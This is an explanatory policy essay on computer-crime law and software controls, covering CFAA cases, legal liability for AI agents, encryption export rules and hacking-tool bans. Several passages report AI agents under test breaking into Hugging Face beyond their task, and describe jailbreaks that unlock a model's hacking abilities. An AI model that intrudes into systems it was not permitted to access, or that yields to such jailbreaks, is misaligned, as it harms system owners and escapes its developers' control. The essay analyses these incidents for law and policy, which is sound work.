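In 2006, Lori Drew, a Missouri mother, helped create a MySpace profile for an invented boy to find out what a 13-year-old neighbor, Megan Meier, was saying about Drew's daughter. Megan killed herself after the "boy" turned on her. Missouri prosecutors found no state law to charge Drew under. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace was based, charged her under the CFAA because the profile broke the site's rule that users give truthful information. A jury convicted her of misdemeanors in 2008, but Judge George Wu threw out the convictions the next year, holding that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague if breaking a website's terms were enough for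 a crime. The prosecution was misdirected as well, since the breach of MySpace's terms had little to do with why anyone wanted her punished.

David Nosal left an executive search firm and persuaded former colleagues to download names from its confidential database so that he could start a competing business. They had valid passwords, but company policy forbade this use. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that violating limits on how someone uses information does not exceed authorized access. Judge Alex Kozinski warned that the government's reading would make criminals of people who played games at work or lied about their looks on a dating site. But in 2016 the same court upheld Nosal's convictions for a later stage of the scheme, when people whose access the firm had revoked borrowed an employee's password. Courts elsewhere had read the Act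 more broadly, so the same conduct could be a federal crime in Florida but not in California.

The prosecution of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, never produced a ruling. In 2010 and early 2011 he used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network, which was open to visitors, to download millions of articles from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals. Prosecutors eventually brought 13 felony counts, most of them under the CFAA, with maximum sentences totaling decades, although they offered a plea deal of about six months. He killed himself in January 2013, before trial. The case is a weaker example of the Act reaching ordinary use than Drew's, though critics often cite it as one, because Swartz changed his computer's address when JSTOR and MIT blocked it and hid a laptop in a wiring closet. The stronger criticism is that the penalties bore little relation to the harm, especially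 as JSTOR had settled with him and did not want a prosecution.

The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017 and invoked the CFAA. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in preliminary rulings in 2019 and 2022, holding that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages that anyone can view without a password. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment, which suggests that websites can protect some of their interests without a hacking law.

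### Van Buren and what it left open

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The man who paid him was working with the FBI. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Someone allowed to open a file does not commit the offense by opening it for a bad reason. She compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, and said the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity."

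Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the law often makes permission depend on purpose. For example, a valet who may park a car may not take it for a joyride. This is a reasonable account of property law, but computer users often face several thousand words of conditions that can change without notice, and valets rarely do.

A footnote in Barrett's opinion left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or written policy can do it too. If a policy is enough, an employer could declare a whole database off limits for personal use and restore much of the coverage the Court had removed from the law.

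In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to bring "exceeds authorized access" cases only where code or configuration, not just a contract, blocks access to part of the computer. It also told them not to charge good-faith security research, meaning testing for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and make systems safer. The policy was sensible but weak, because a later attorney general can withdraw it and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue.

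### The case for the Act

The guilty pleas of the 414s show that the Act filled a real gap. Its defenders say that most prosecutions concern real intrusions, and the famous misuses are probably not typical. Albert Gonzalez, for example, received a 20-year sentence in 2010 for leading thefts of tens of millions of payment card numbers from retailers and card processors. Conduct like his would still be a crime under even the narrowest reading of the Act.

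The first major prosecution under the Act was of Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He had designed it to limit its own copying, but he underestimated how fast it would spread, and it crashed machines at universities and military sites across the country. Morris argued that he had not meant to damage anything. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without authorization. The Act could therefore be used against an outbreak of self-copying software, as long as its author intended it to enter other people's machines.

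### Who breaks in when an AI agent does it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu pointed out in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. But the CFAA's main access offense requires a person to enter a computer intentionally, and a developer can say that it gave its agents a test and never intended them to enter anyone else's computers. That is a better defense than Morris had, though it probably weakens with repetition, because a company that keeps running agents after several break-ins has a harder time claiming surprise.

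A person who sends an agent to a shopping website, by contrast, intends the visit. If the website's rules forbid agents, the wording of the Act may fit the harmless shopper better than the developer whose agent hacked a company without being told to.

The Ninth Circuit considered the shopping case in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop for the user. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which tell it where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out, and Perplexity chose not to label the assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon block them.

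Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet's agent from Amazon's site while the case continued. She relied on a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* summarizes that decision as letting a website withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Chesney's order never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold and then vacated it on August 4.

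The judges reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The agent was "a tool, not a person," as quoted in Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). The judges also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes their concern that a ruling against Perplexity could expose ordinary users to prosecution. Amazon can still pursue contract and tort claims, and Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that it has asked the full court to rehear the case.

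The decision avoids repeating the Act's old breadth, at least for now, but it depends heavily on how Comet is built. If the same assistant ran on Perplexity's servers and connected to Amazon directly, the answer might change, even though the effect on Amazon would be nearly the same. Treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon also leaves users exposed to the unresolved question from *Van Buren*. If a customer with a valid account uses an agent that Amazon's terms forbid, nobody yet knows whether breaking those terms makes that customer's access unauthorized. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a more direct answer in a draft bill that would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit agents their users choose, on fair terms, as described in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026).

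The court's reasoning may help victims of rogue agents. If an agent is a tool, and it runs on its developer's own machines with no customer directing it, the developer looks like the person using it. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

### The suit against OpenAI under California law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, tried to get around this problem on September 29, 2026, when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. California's computer-access law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST combined this with a newer state law that prevents defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI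 calls the suit "completely without merit."

Even with a defense removed, LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The new law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but LASST says no agent has hacked it, as far as it knows. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reported that the group claims a right to sue under the state's unfair competition law. That law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the case could fail before a judge considers who was responsible for the agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not.

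LASST wants a court order that stops OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it is not asking for damages. The suit targets a frontier developer and conduct that nearly everyone would call hacking, so it is better targeted than the prosecution of Drew. The risk is that a court could define "permission" too narrowly. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit read the California law as covering people who log in with a valid password and then take data they are not allowed to use, which is close to the interpretation of the federal Act that *Van Buren* later rejected. An order that adopted this meaning could prohibit OpenAI's agents from doing what Comet does. A judge could avoid that by prohibiting only the bypassing of passwords and other technical barriers.

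California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A state attorney general can usually sue without having been a victim. A case about missing safeguards also concerns the company's precautions, which are easier to judge than what it knew about its agents' plans.

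### Would new federal rules fit better?

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, would write a similar idea into federal law. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

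The rule for developers fixes the main gap because liability depends on what a company should have done about a known capability, not on proof that anyone wanted a break-in. The rule covers only agents that are able to hack, but almost any agent that writes good code can probably find some way into a badly defended computer, so this condition would exclude very few developers. Whether a developer broke the law would then depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI can hire people to work that out, but someone who modifies an open-source agent at home may not know the question exists, and could face criminal charges for getting it wrong.

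As MeriTalk describes it, the operator rule has a drafting problem. The user must knowingly run the agent, which every user does, and the agent must be reckless, though it has no legal state of mind. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley proposed a narrower rule in an op-ed, under which users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way." The final text should use that standard. The bill also borrows its offenses from the CFAA, along with the uncertainty about website terms. In *Power Ventures*, the time that Facebook's employees spent responding to unwanted access counted as loss, so a company might also claim loss for time spent responding to unwanted shopping agents. Congress could prevent this by requiring that the agent get past a technical barrier.

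Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, discussed the intent problem at a Senate hearing the day before the senators announced their bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported his view that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking laws. He thought negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might already cover some of these incidents, but he told Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, that he preferred a clear statute to "a lot of confusing case law." At a later panel in Washington, covered by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, speakers warned against presuming a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. This is a good reason to rely more on civil liability than on prison, particularly where several people have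 modified an open-source model.

Ohm suggested giving consumers a right to sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The Act already lets victims who have lost at least $5,000 sue, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that they generally have to show intentional or knowing conduct. A new right to sue would therefore add little unless Congress also changed that requirement.

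His other proposal does change it. He asked lawmakers to consider strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, when agents cause physical injury, death, or damage to critical infrastructure. Courts would not have to decide what a developer intended or whether a website's terms withdrew permission, and a shopper whose agent merely ignored Amazon's rules would not be liable. A hobbyist would be liable only if the agent did grave damage, though compensation that a large company could survive might then ruin an individual. The same limit would probably also exclude the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody. Lawmakers would therefore also need a negligence rule to cover less damaging break-ins, including those that are early signs of worse ones.

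## Can governments control software that anyone can copy?

The United States has tried to control where software goes, first by treating encryption programs as weapons and then, in June 2026, by requiring a license before foreigners could use two AI models. Encryption programs got abroad from the start despite the controls, though the controls may have delayed their spread by some years, which would have helped the intelligence agencies. The AI controls took effect within hours because the models ran only on computers where their developer or its cloud partners could cut off access.

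### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its main users were armed forces, diplomats and spies. American and British codebreakers had read German and Japanese messages during the Second World War, and the NSA still depended on reading other countries' messages. The US government therefore put cryptographic systems and software on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles.

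Exporting anything on the list required a license from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Giving technical data to a foreigner inside the United States also counted as an export. The privacy group EPIC pointed out in a court brief that people who published a listed item without a license risked seizure and prosecution. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

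Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He hurried because a Senate crime bill urged makers of communications equipment to guarantee the government access to messages. Somebody posted PGP on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions. By the time prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, people around the world were using PGP, and MIT Press had also published its source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from the pages.

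Published books could leave the country because the State Department did not treat them as munitions. In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Officials replied that the book was in the public domain and outside their control. Karn then asked about a disk containing the code printed in the book's last part, and they ruled that the disk was a defense article. In an explanation posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, they said that each listing had its own file with "the capability of being easily compiled into an executable subroutine." The US State Department (1995) rejected Karn's appeal, and he lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

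The distinction between printed code and code on a disk made some sense, though critics mocked it, because a disk saves hours of typing and correcting mistakes. But only one person has to do the typing. After that, copies cost almost nothing, so a rule that makes the first copy harder to produce does little to limit the rest.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system itself. In 1992 he asked the State Department about Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function, a type of software the rules did not restrict, into an encryption method. Officials told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued, and Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, held that this licensing of speech about encryption was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

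The Ninth Circuit agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme." The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for encryption, and one of the judges in the majority saw merit in that view, according to Internet Library. Both sides were partly right, since programmers explain ideas to each other in code and computers can run the same text. The case never settled the question, because the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

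### The arithmetic of a 40-bit key

The government did let companies export weak encryption. From 1992, they could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. An n-bit key is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the time needed to try them all. Trying every 128-bit key therefore takes 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

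In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys per second. It was designed for a 56-bit cipher, but its speed gives an idea of the differences.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key at 90 billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

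On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. Even a machine a million times faster would need thousands of times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

Breaking 40-bit encryption did not require special equipment. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit connection from Netscape's web browser in eight days. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The 40-bit export limit therefore exposed foreign customers to criminals and rival governments as well as to the NSA.

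The software company Lotus tried to make messages encrypted by the export version of its Notes program easier for only the NSA to read. The program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits with each message in a form that only the NSA could read. Anyone else trying to break the encryption had to search about 17 million times as many keys as the NSA, which had only 40 bits left to find.

### The Clipper chip

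In April 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed a similar bargain for telephones. The Clipper chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key, using a secret method that the NSA had designed, and the government would keep a way to listen. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, each chip had a permanent key split into two parts, and neither part was any use alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, held one part, and an office in the Treasury held the other.

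At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and the temporary key for that call, which was locked with the chip's permanent key. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, get both parts of the permanent key from the two agencies, unlock the temporary key and decrypt the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users of the Clipper chip could keep its encryption while defeating the key escrow meant to give police access. Each chip sent a block of data that police could use to recover the encryption key, and the receiving chip checked that block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. By repeated guessing, a user could produce a false block that the receiving chip would accept but police could not use. The guessing was slow enough to be awkward for phone calls, but it undermined the system's main purpose, guaranteed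 police access.

Buyers had other reasons to avoid the chip, and the government ended up as its main customer. Foreign customers did not want phones whose keys the American government held, and independent experts could not freely examine its secret encryption method. The chip was also voluntary, so a criminal who feared a wiretap could choose something else, such as PGP.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

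In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the government to recover keys. In January 2000 the administration dropped most of the remaining limits. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and programmers could post public source code online if they notified the government.

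But web servers and browsers still contained the weak export modes. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone who could intercept a connection tricked the browser and server into using a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so its keys must be much longer than those in the table to provide the same security. An attacker could factor a 512-bit key in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, and so was the NSA's public website. In May another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

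The export rules were only one cause of FREAK. The attack also needed a bug in the user's software, and companies had had 15 years to delete the old modes. But programmers wrote those modes only because of the rules, which were never meant to weaken encryption for Americans.

### Was the delay worth anything?

NSA and FBI officials had a better argument for export controls than this history suggests. They knew that a determined foreign government could get strong encryption, but they argued that most people use whatever comes with their software, so weak defaults would let the agencies keep reading a great deal of traffic for some years. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, broadly agreed in a 1996 report. It found that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption and recommended relaxing them gradually.

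The slow adoption of PGP supports this, since it was free from 1991 but most email users never installed it. But the most important targets had alternatives. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, although only some were strong. Displacement in the earlier formula was therefore probably high among careful adversaries and low among everyone else. The value of the delay then depends on how much useful intelligence came from careless people, which outsiders can't check because the results are secret. The controls probably did delay the spread of strong encryption, but they also left many people who threatened nobody with weaker security.

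### The directive of June 12, 2026

Commerce officials later tried to apply export rules to intrusion software, and in 2026 they applied them to AI models. On June 9, the frontier AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking tasks. Bypassing such safeguards is called jailbreaking.

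On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Export law still treats a foreigner's access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe.

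Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a jailbreak of Fable 5 by researchers at Amazon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. They also said that Anthropic had brushed off the government's concerns and knew this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. President Trump had signed the order on June 2, setting up a voluntary system for showing models to the government before release.

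Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July, testifying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter but said the law did not require them to. The concern about safeguards also had some outside support. By Anthropic's own account, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress in early tests toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

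Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to consist of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that recalling models by this standard would stop nearly all new releases if it applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that the government's first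 call gave no details, just a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that three less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities as in Amazon's report. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 security executives and researchers, including Schneier, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good."

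Anthropic has the stronger public case on the specific report, but most of the public evidence is its own, and it had an obvious commercial interest in the result. According to S&P Global, Kessler described the government's assessments without giving their findings. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on June 18 for the technical evaluations behind the order. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

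### From shutdown to withdrawal

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. The filter treats a symptom, much like the shoe rule at airports. Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access for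 testing could do more, since testers might find other jailbreaks before a model is released to the public.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. His letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### Why Anthropic could switch off Fable 5

Fable 5 runs in a data center and sends users only its answers, never a copy of the model, so Anthropic could cut off every user at once. PGP's users had the whole program on their own machines, and no order to Zimmermann could have removed it. An open-weight model is like PGP in this respect. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) notes that neither the vendor nor a government can easily withdraw one after release, which also makes open weights a possible route for a rogue AI outbreak.

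The law had developed around copies. In Karn's case the government allowed the export of the book but not the disk. In 2026 it restricted the use of software even though no copy was leaving the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote access to software as outside export control, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power.

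Central control also gives customers a reason to leave, and future directives cannot reach those who switch to downloaded models. PYMNTS reported that business interest in open-weight models, some of them Chinese, grew after the restrictions, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch." These reports describe sentiment and do not measure how many customers switched.

In the formula from the first section, displacement was close to complete for the tasks in Amazon's report, because other models could do them, so the shutdown removed almost no harm. Displacement was close to zero for hacking abilities that only the Mythos-class models had, so the shutdown could have prevented a lot of harm there. The directive was worthwhile only if the jailbreak, or a better one that someone was about to find, opened those abilities to the public. The best argument for acting early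 is that Anthropic itself had said universal jailbreaks would probably appear eventually, but this argument also applies to any equally capable model from another developer.

### Did nationality track the risk?

Nationality was a poor guide to who might misuse the models, since a jailbreak works equally well for anyone who types it. Under the letter, a Canadian legal assistant needed a license to use Fable 5, but an American criminal did not. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. A foreign intelligence service could have used a stolen American account or hired an American. Although Lutnick's legal grounds concerned military intelligence in particular countries, the restriction covered every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

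The rule is partly defensible because most foreign intelligence officers are foreign nationals, so it did cover the people Lutnick named, along with a vast number of others. Commerce also already had power under export law and could use it the same day. Romano describes Congress acting similarly in a crisis, when lawmakers enact the proposals that happen to be ready. If the first request was to take Fable 5 down completely, officials may have wanted a recall and based the rule on nationality because the statute required it.

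Lutnick's own exemption on June 26 is also evidence that vetting customers fits the risk better than checking nationality, at least for a model that few people need. It let approved organizations use Mythos 5 and covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could go on to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so every developer would know the limits. That would be a capability-based rule. When a Republican congressman asked Kessler in July whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

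## Do bans on hacking tools weaken defenders?

Bans on hacking tools have weakened defenders somewhat, mainly in the months after a new rule appeared, when nobody knew how widely it would apply. Honest testers have rarely faced charges over a tool, but some withdrew programs or research anyway. Safeguards on AI models now cause the same problem, because a safeguard that blocks questions about attack code also blocks people investigating an attack.

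### Why one program serves both sides

Nmap, a free network scanner, shows which of a computer's services outsiders can reach. Administrators use it to decide which services to switch off, and intruders use it to choose a way in. John the Ripper guesses passwords, so a thief can use the same program to log in as an employee that a company uses to find employees with weak passwords. Security testers also need exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw, because running one is often the best way to confirm that a repair worked.

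A law can't separate defensive and criminal uses of a hacking tool by describing what the program does. It has to depend on what the user intends, what the author designed the program for, or whether an official has licensed it. Intent is the fairest test, but police may have to seize a tester's laptop to establish it. Design is a poor guide to use, since criminals use commercial testing software such as Cobalt Strike and defenders study criminals' malware. Licensing settles the question in advance, but everyone has to wait for approval.

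### Germany's section 202c

Section 202c of the German criminal code took effect in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program "whose purpose" is to commit such an offense. The maximum sentence was one year and is now two. Popp (2007) called laws of this type "software offences" and traced them to European agreements. One of those, the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, states that its tool provision does not cover authorized testing, but the German text contains no such statement.

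Researchers could not tell whose purpose counted under the law, so some took precautions. The developers of KisMAC, a wireless network scanner, moved the project out of Germany, and the security researcher Stefan Esser took exploit code off his website. Others tested the law by reporting possible violations. A trade magazine filed a criminal complaint against the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, for linking to the password cracker John the Ripper, and the editor of another magazine reported himself for distributing tools on a disc. Prosecutors pursued neither case.

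In May 2009, Germany's constitutional court (BVerfG) removed much of the uncertainty in *2 BvR 2233/07*. The law covers a program only if its author wrote or modified it to commit the offense. Slides from the Chaos Computer Club, *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, quote the further requirement that this intention be objectively evident. Being suitable for crime is not enough, so ordinary dual-use tools are legal. Testers may also obtain programs written for crime if the test is authorized, because they are not preparing an offense.

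The ruling gives less protection to someone who tests a system without being asked. Section 202a, the German law on unauthorized access, applies regardless of motive, so a researcher who obtains an attack program for an uninvited test may still be preparing a crime. The justice ministry's draft reform, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024), would have permitted access that was necessary to find a flaw, if the researcher intended to report it to someone able to fix it. The draft left section 202c unchanged because the ministry reasoned that once such access was legal, preparing for it would be legal too. That reasoning is sound, but parliament never passed the draft.

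The next government promised legal certainty for security research. According to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*, BSI head Claudia Plattner has called for reform, but the ministry could not give a timetable. In August 2026 the German Informatics Society was still asking for a change. Its white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), argues that the tool ban mostly stops well-meaning researchers, since criminals use the programs regardless. Germany's carmakers also want reform. The Verband der Automobilindustrie's *Änderung von StGB §202a ff "Hackerparagraph" im Sinne der Rechtssicherheit von Penetrationstests* (2024) points out that product-safety rules require them to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks. A car contains parts from many suppliers, and each may have to consent to the tests. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in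 which more than half of the product managers researchers contacted never replied.

### Section 3A in Britain

Britain's equivalent, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, took effect in October 2008. It covers people who make or supply a tool intending it for computer crime, which was not very controversial. It also covers anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for computer crime. Someone who writes a popular scanner knows that somebody will misuse it, so researchers feared that publishing one could be a crime.

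Prosecutors responded with guidance under which they are to consider whether the author developed the tool mainly for crime, whether companies sell it openly, and how many legitimate users it has. Those are sensible questions, but prosecutors can change the guidance, just as the US Justice Department can change its policy on the CFAA. Well-known cases under the section have involved criminal businesses. Adam Mudd, for instance, received a two-year sentence in 2017 for running a service that customers paid to knock websites offline.

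In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defense for researchers who find and report flaws. The defense would help tool authors only if it also covered section 3A.

### Spyware and the export rule of 2013

The strongest case for controlling hacking tools comes from commercial spyware. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had targeted Bahraini activists with FinFisher, which was sold to governments and could record calls and read messages. They later found software from the Italian company Hacking Team on the computers of Ethiopian journalists abroad. The makers of both programs sold finished products, with training and support, to governments that lacked the skill to build their own.

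In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added a category for intrusion software. The drafters tried to spare researchers by controlling the systems that create, deliver or direct such software, rather than the software itself. But they also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software, which could include a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

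The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. Google predicted that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses, partly because its engineers discuss security flaws with colleagues and outsiders abroad. After more than 260 public comments, most of them critical, the department shelved the draft. Google's prediction was plausible but untested, because the rule never took effect.

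Other countries had already adopted the controls, where they did visible but small harm. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Japan that paid researchers to demonstrate flaws in phones, blaming the complexity of the export rules. A student at Northumbria University in England left exploits out of his published dissertation, partly for the same reason. In 2017, the member states exempted technology that people share to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks from the controls. The United States adopted its version in 2022, with a broad license exception for legitimate security work.

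The controls have also allowed prosecutors to charge spyware sellers. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without an export license. The spyware had been used against supporters of the Turkish opposition. But the controls depend on how officials grant licenses. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export license and withdrew it in 2016, after leaked emails had exposed the company's customers. Governments could also buy Pegasus spyware from NSO Group under licenses from Israel, which is not a member. It is hard to show that the controls reduced abuse overall, but they apply to a small number of very important companies, and since 2017 they have interfered much less with research.

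### Canada and the Flipper Zero

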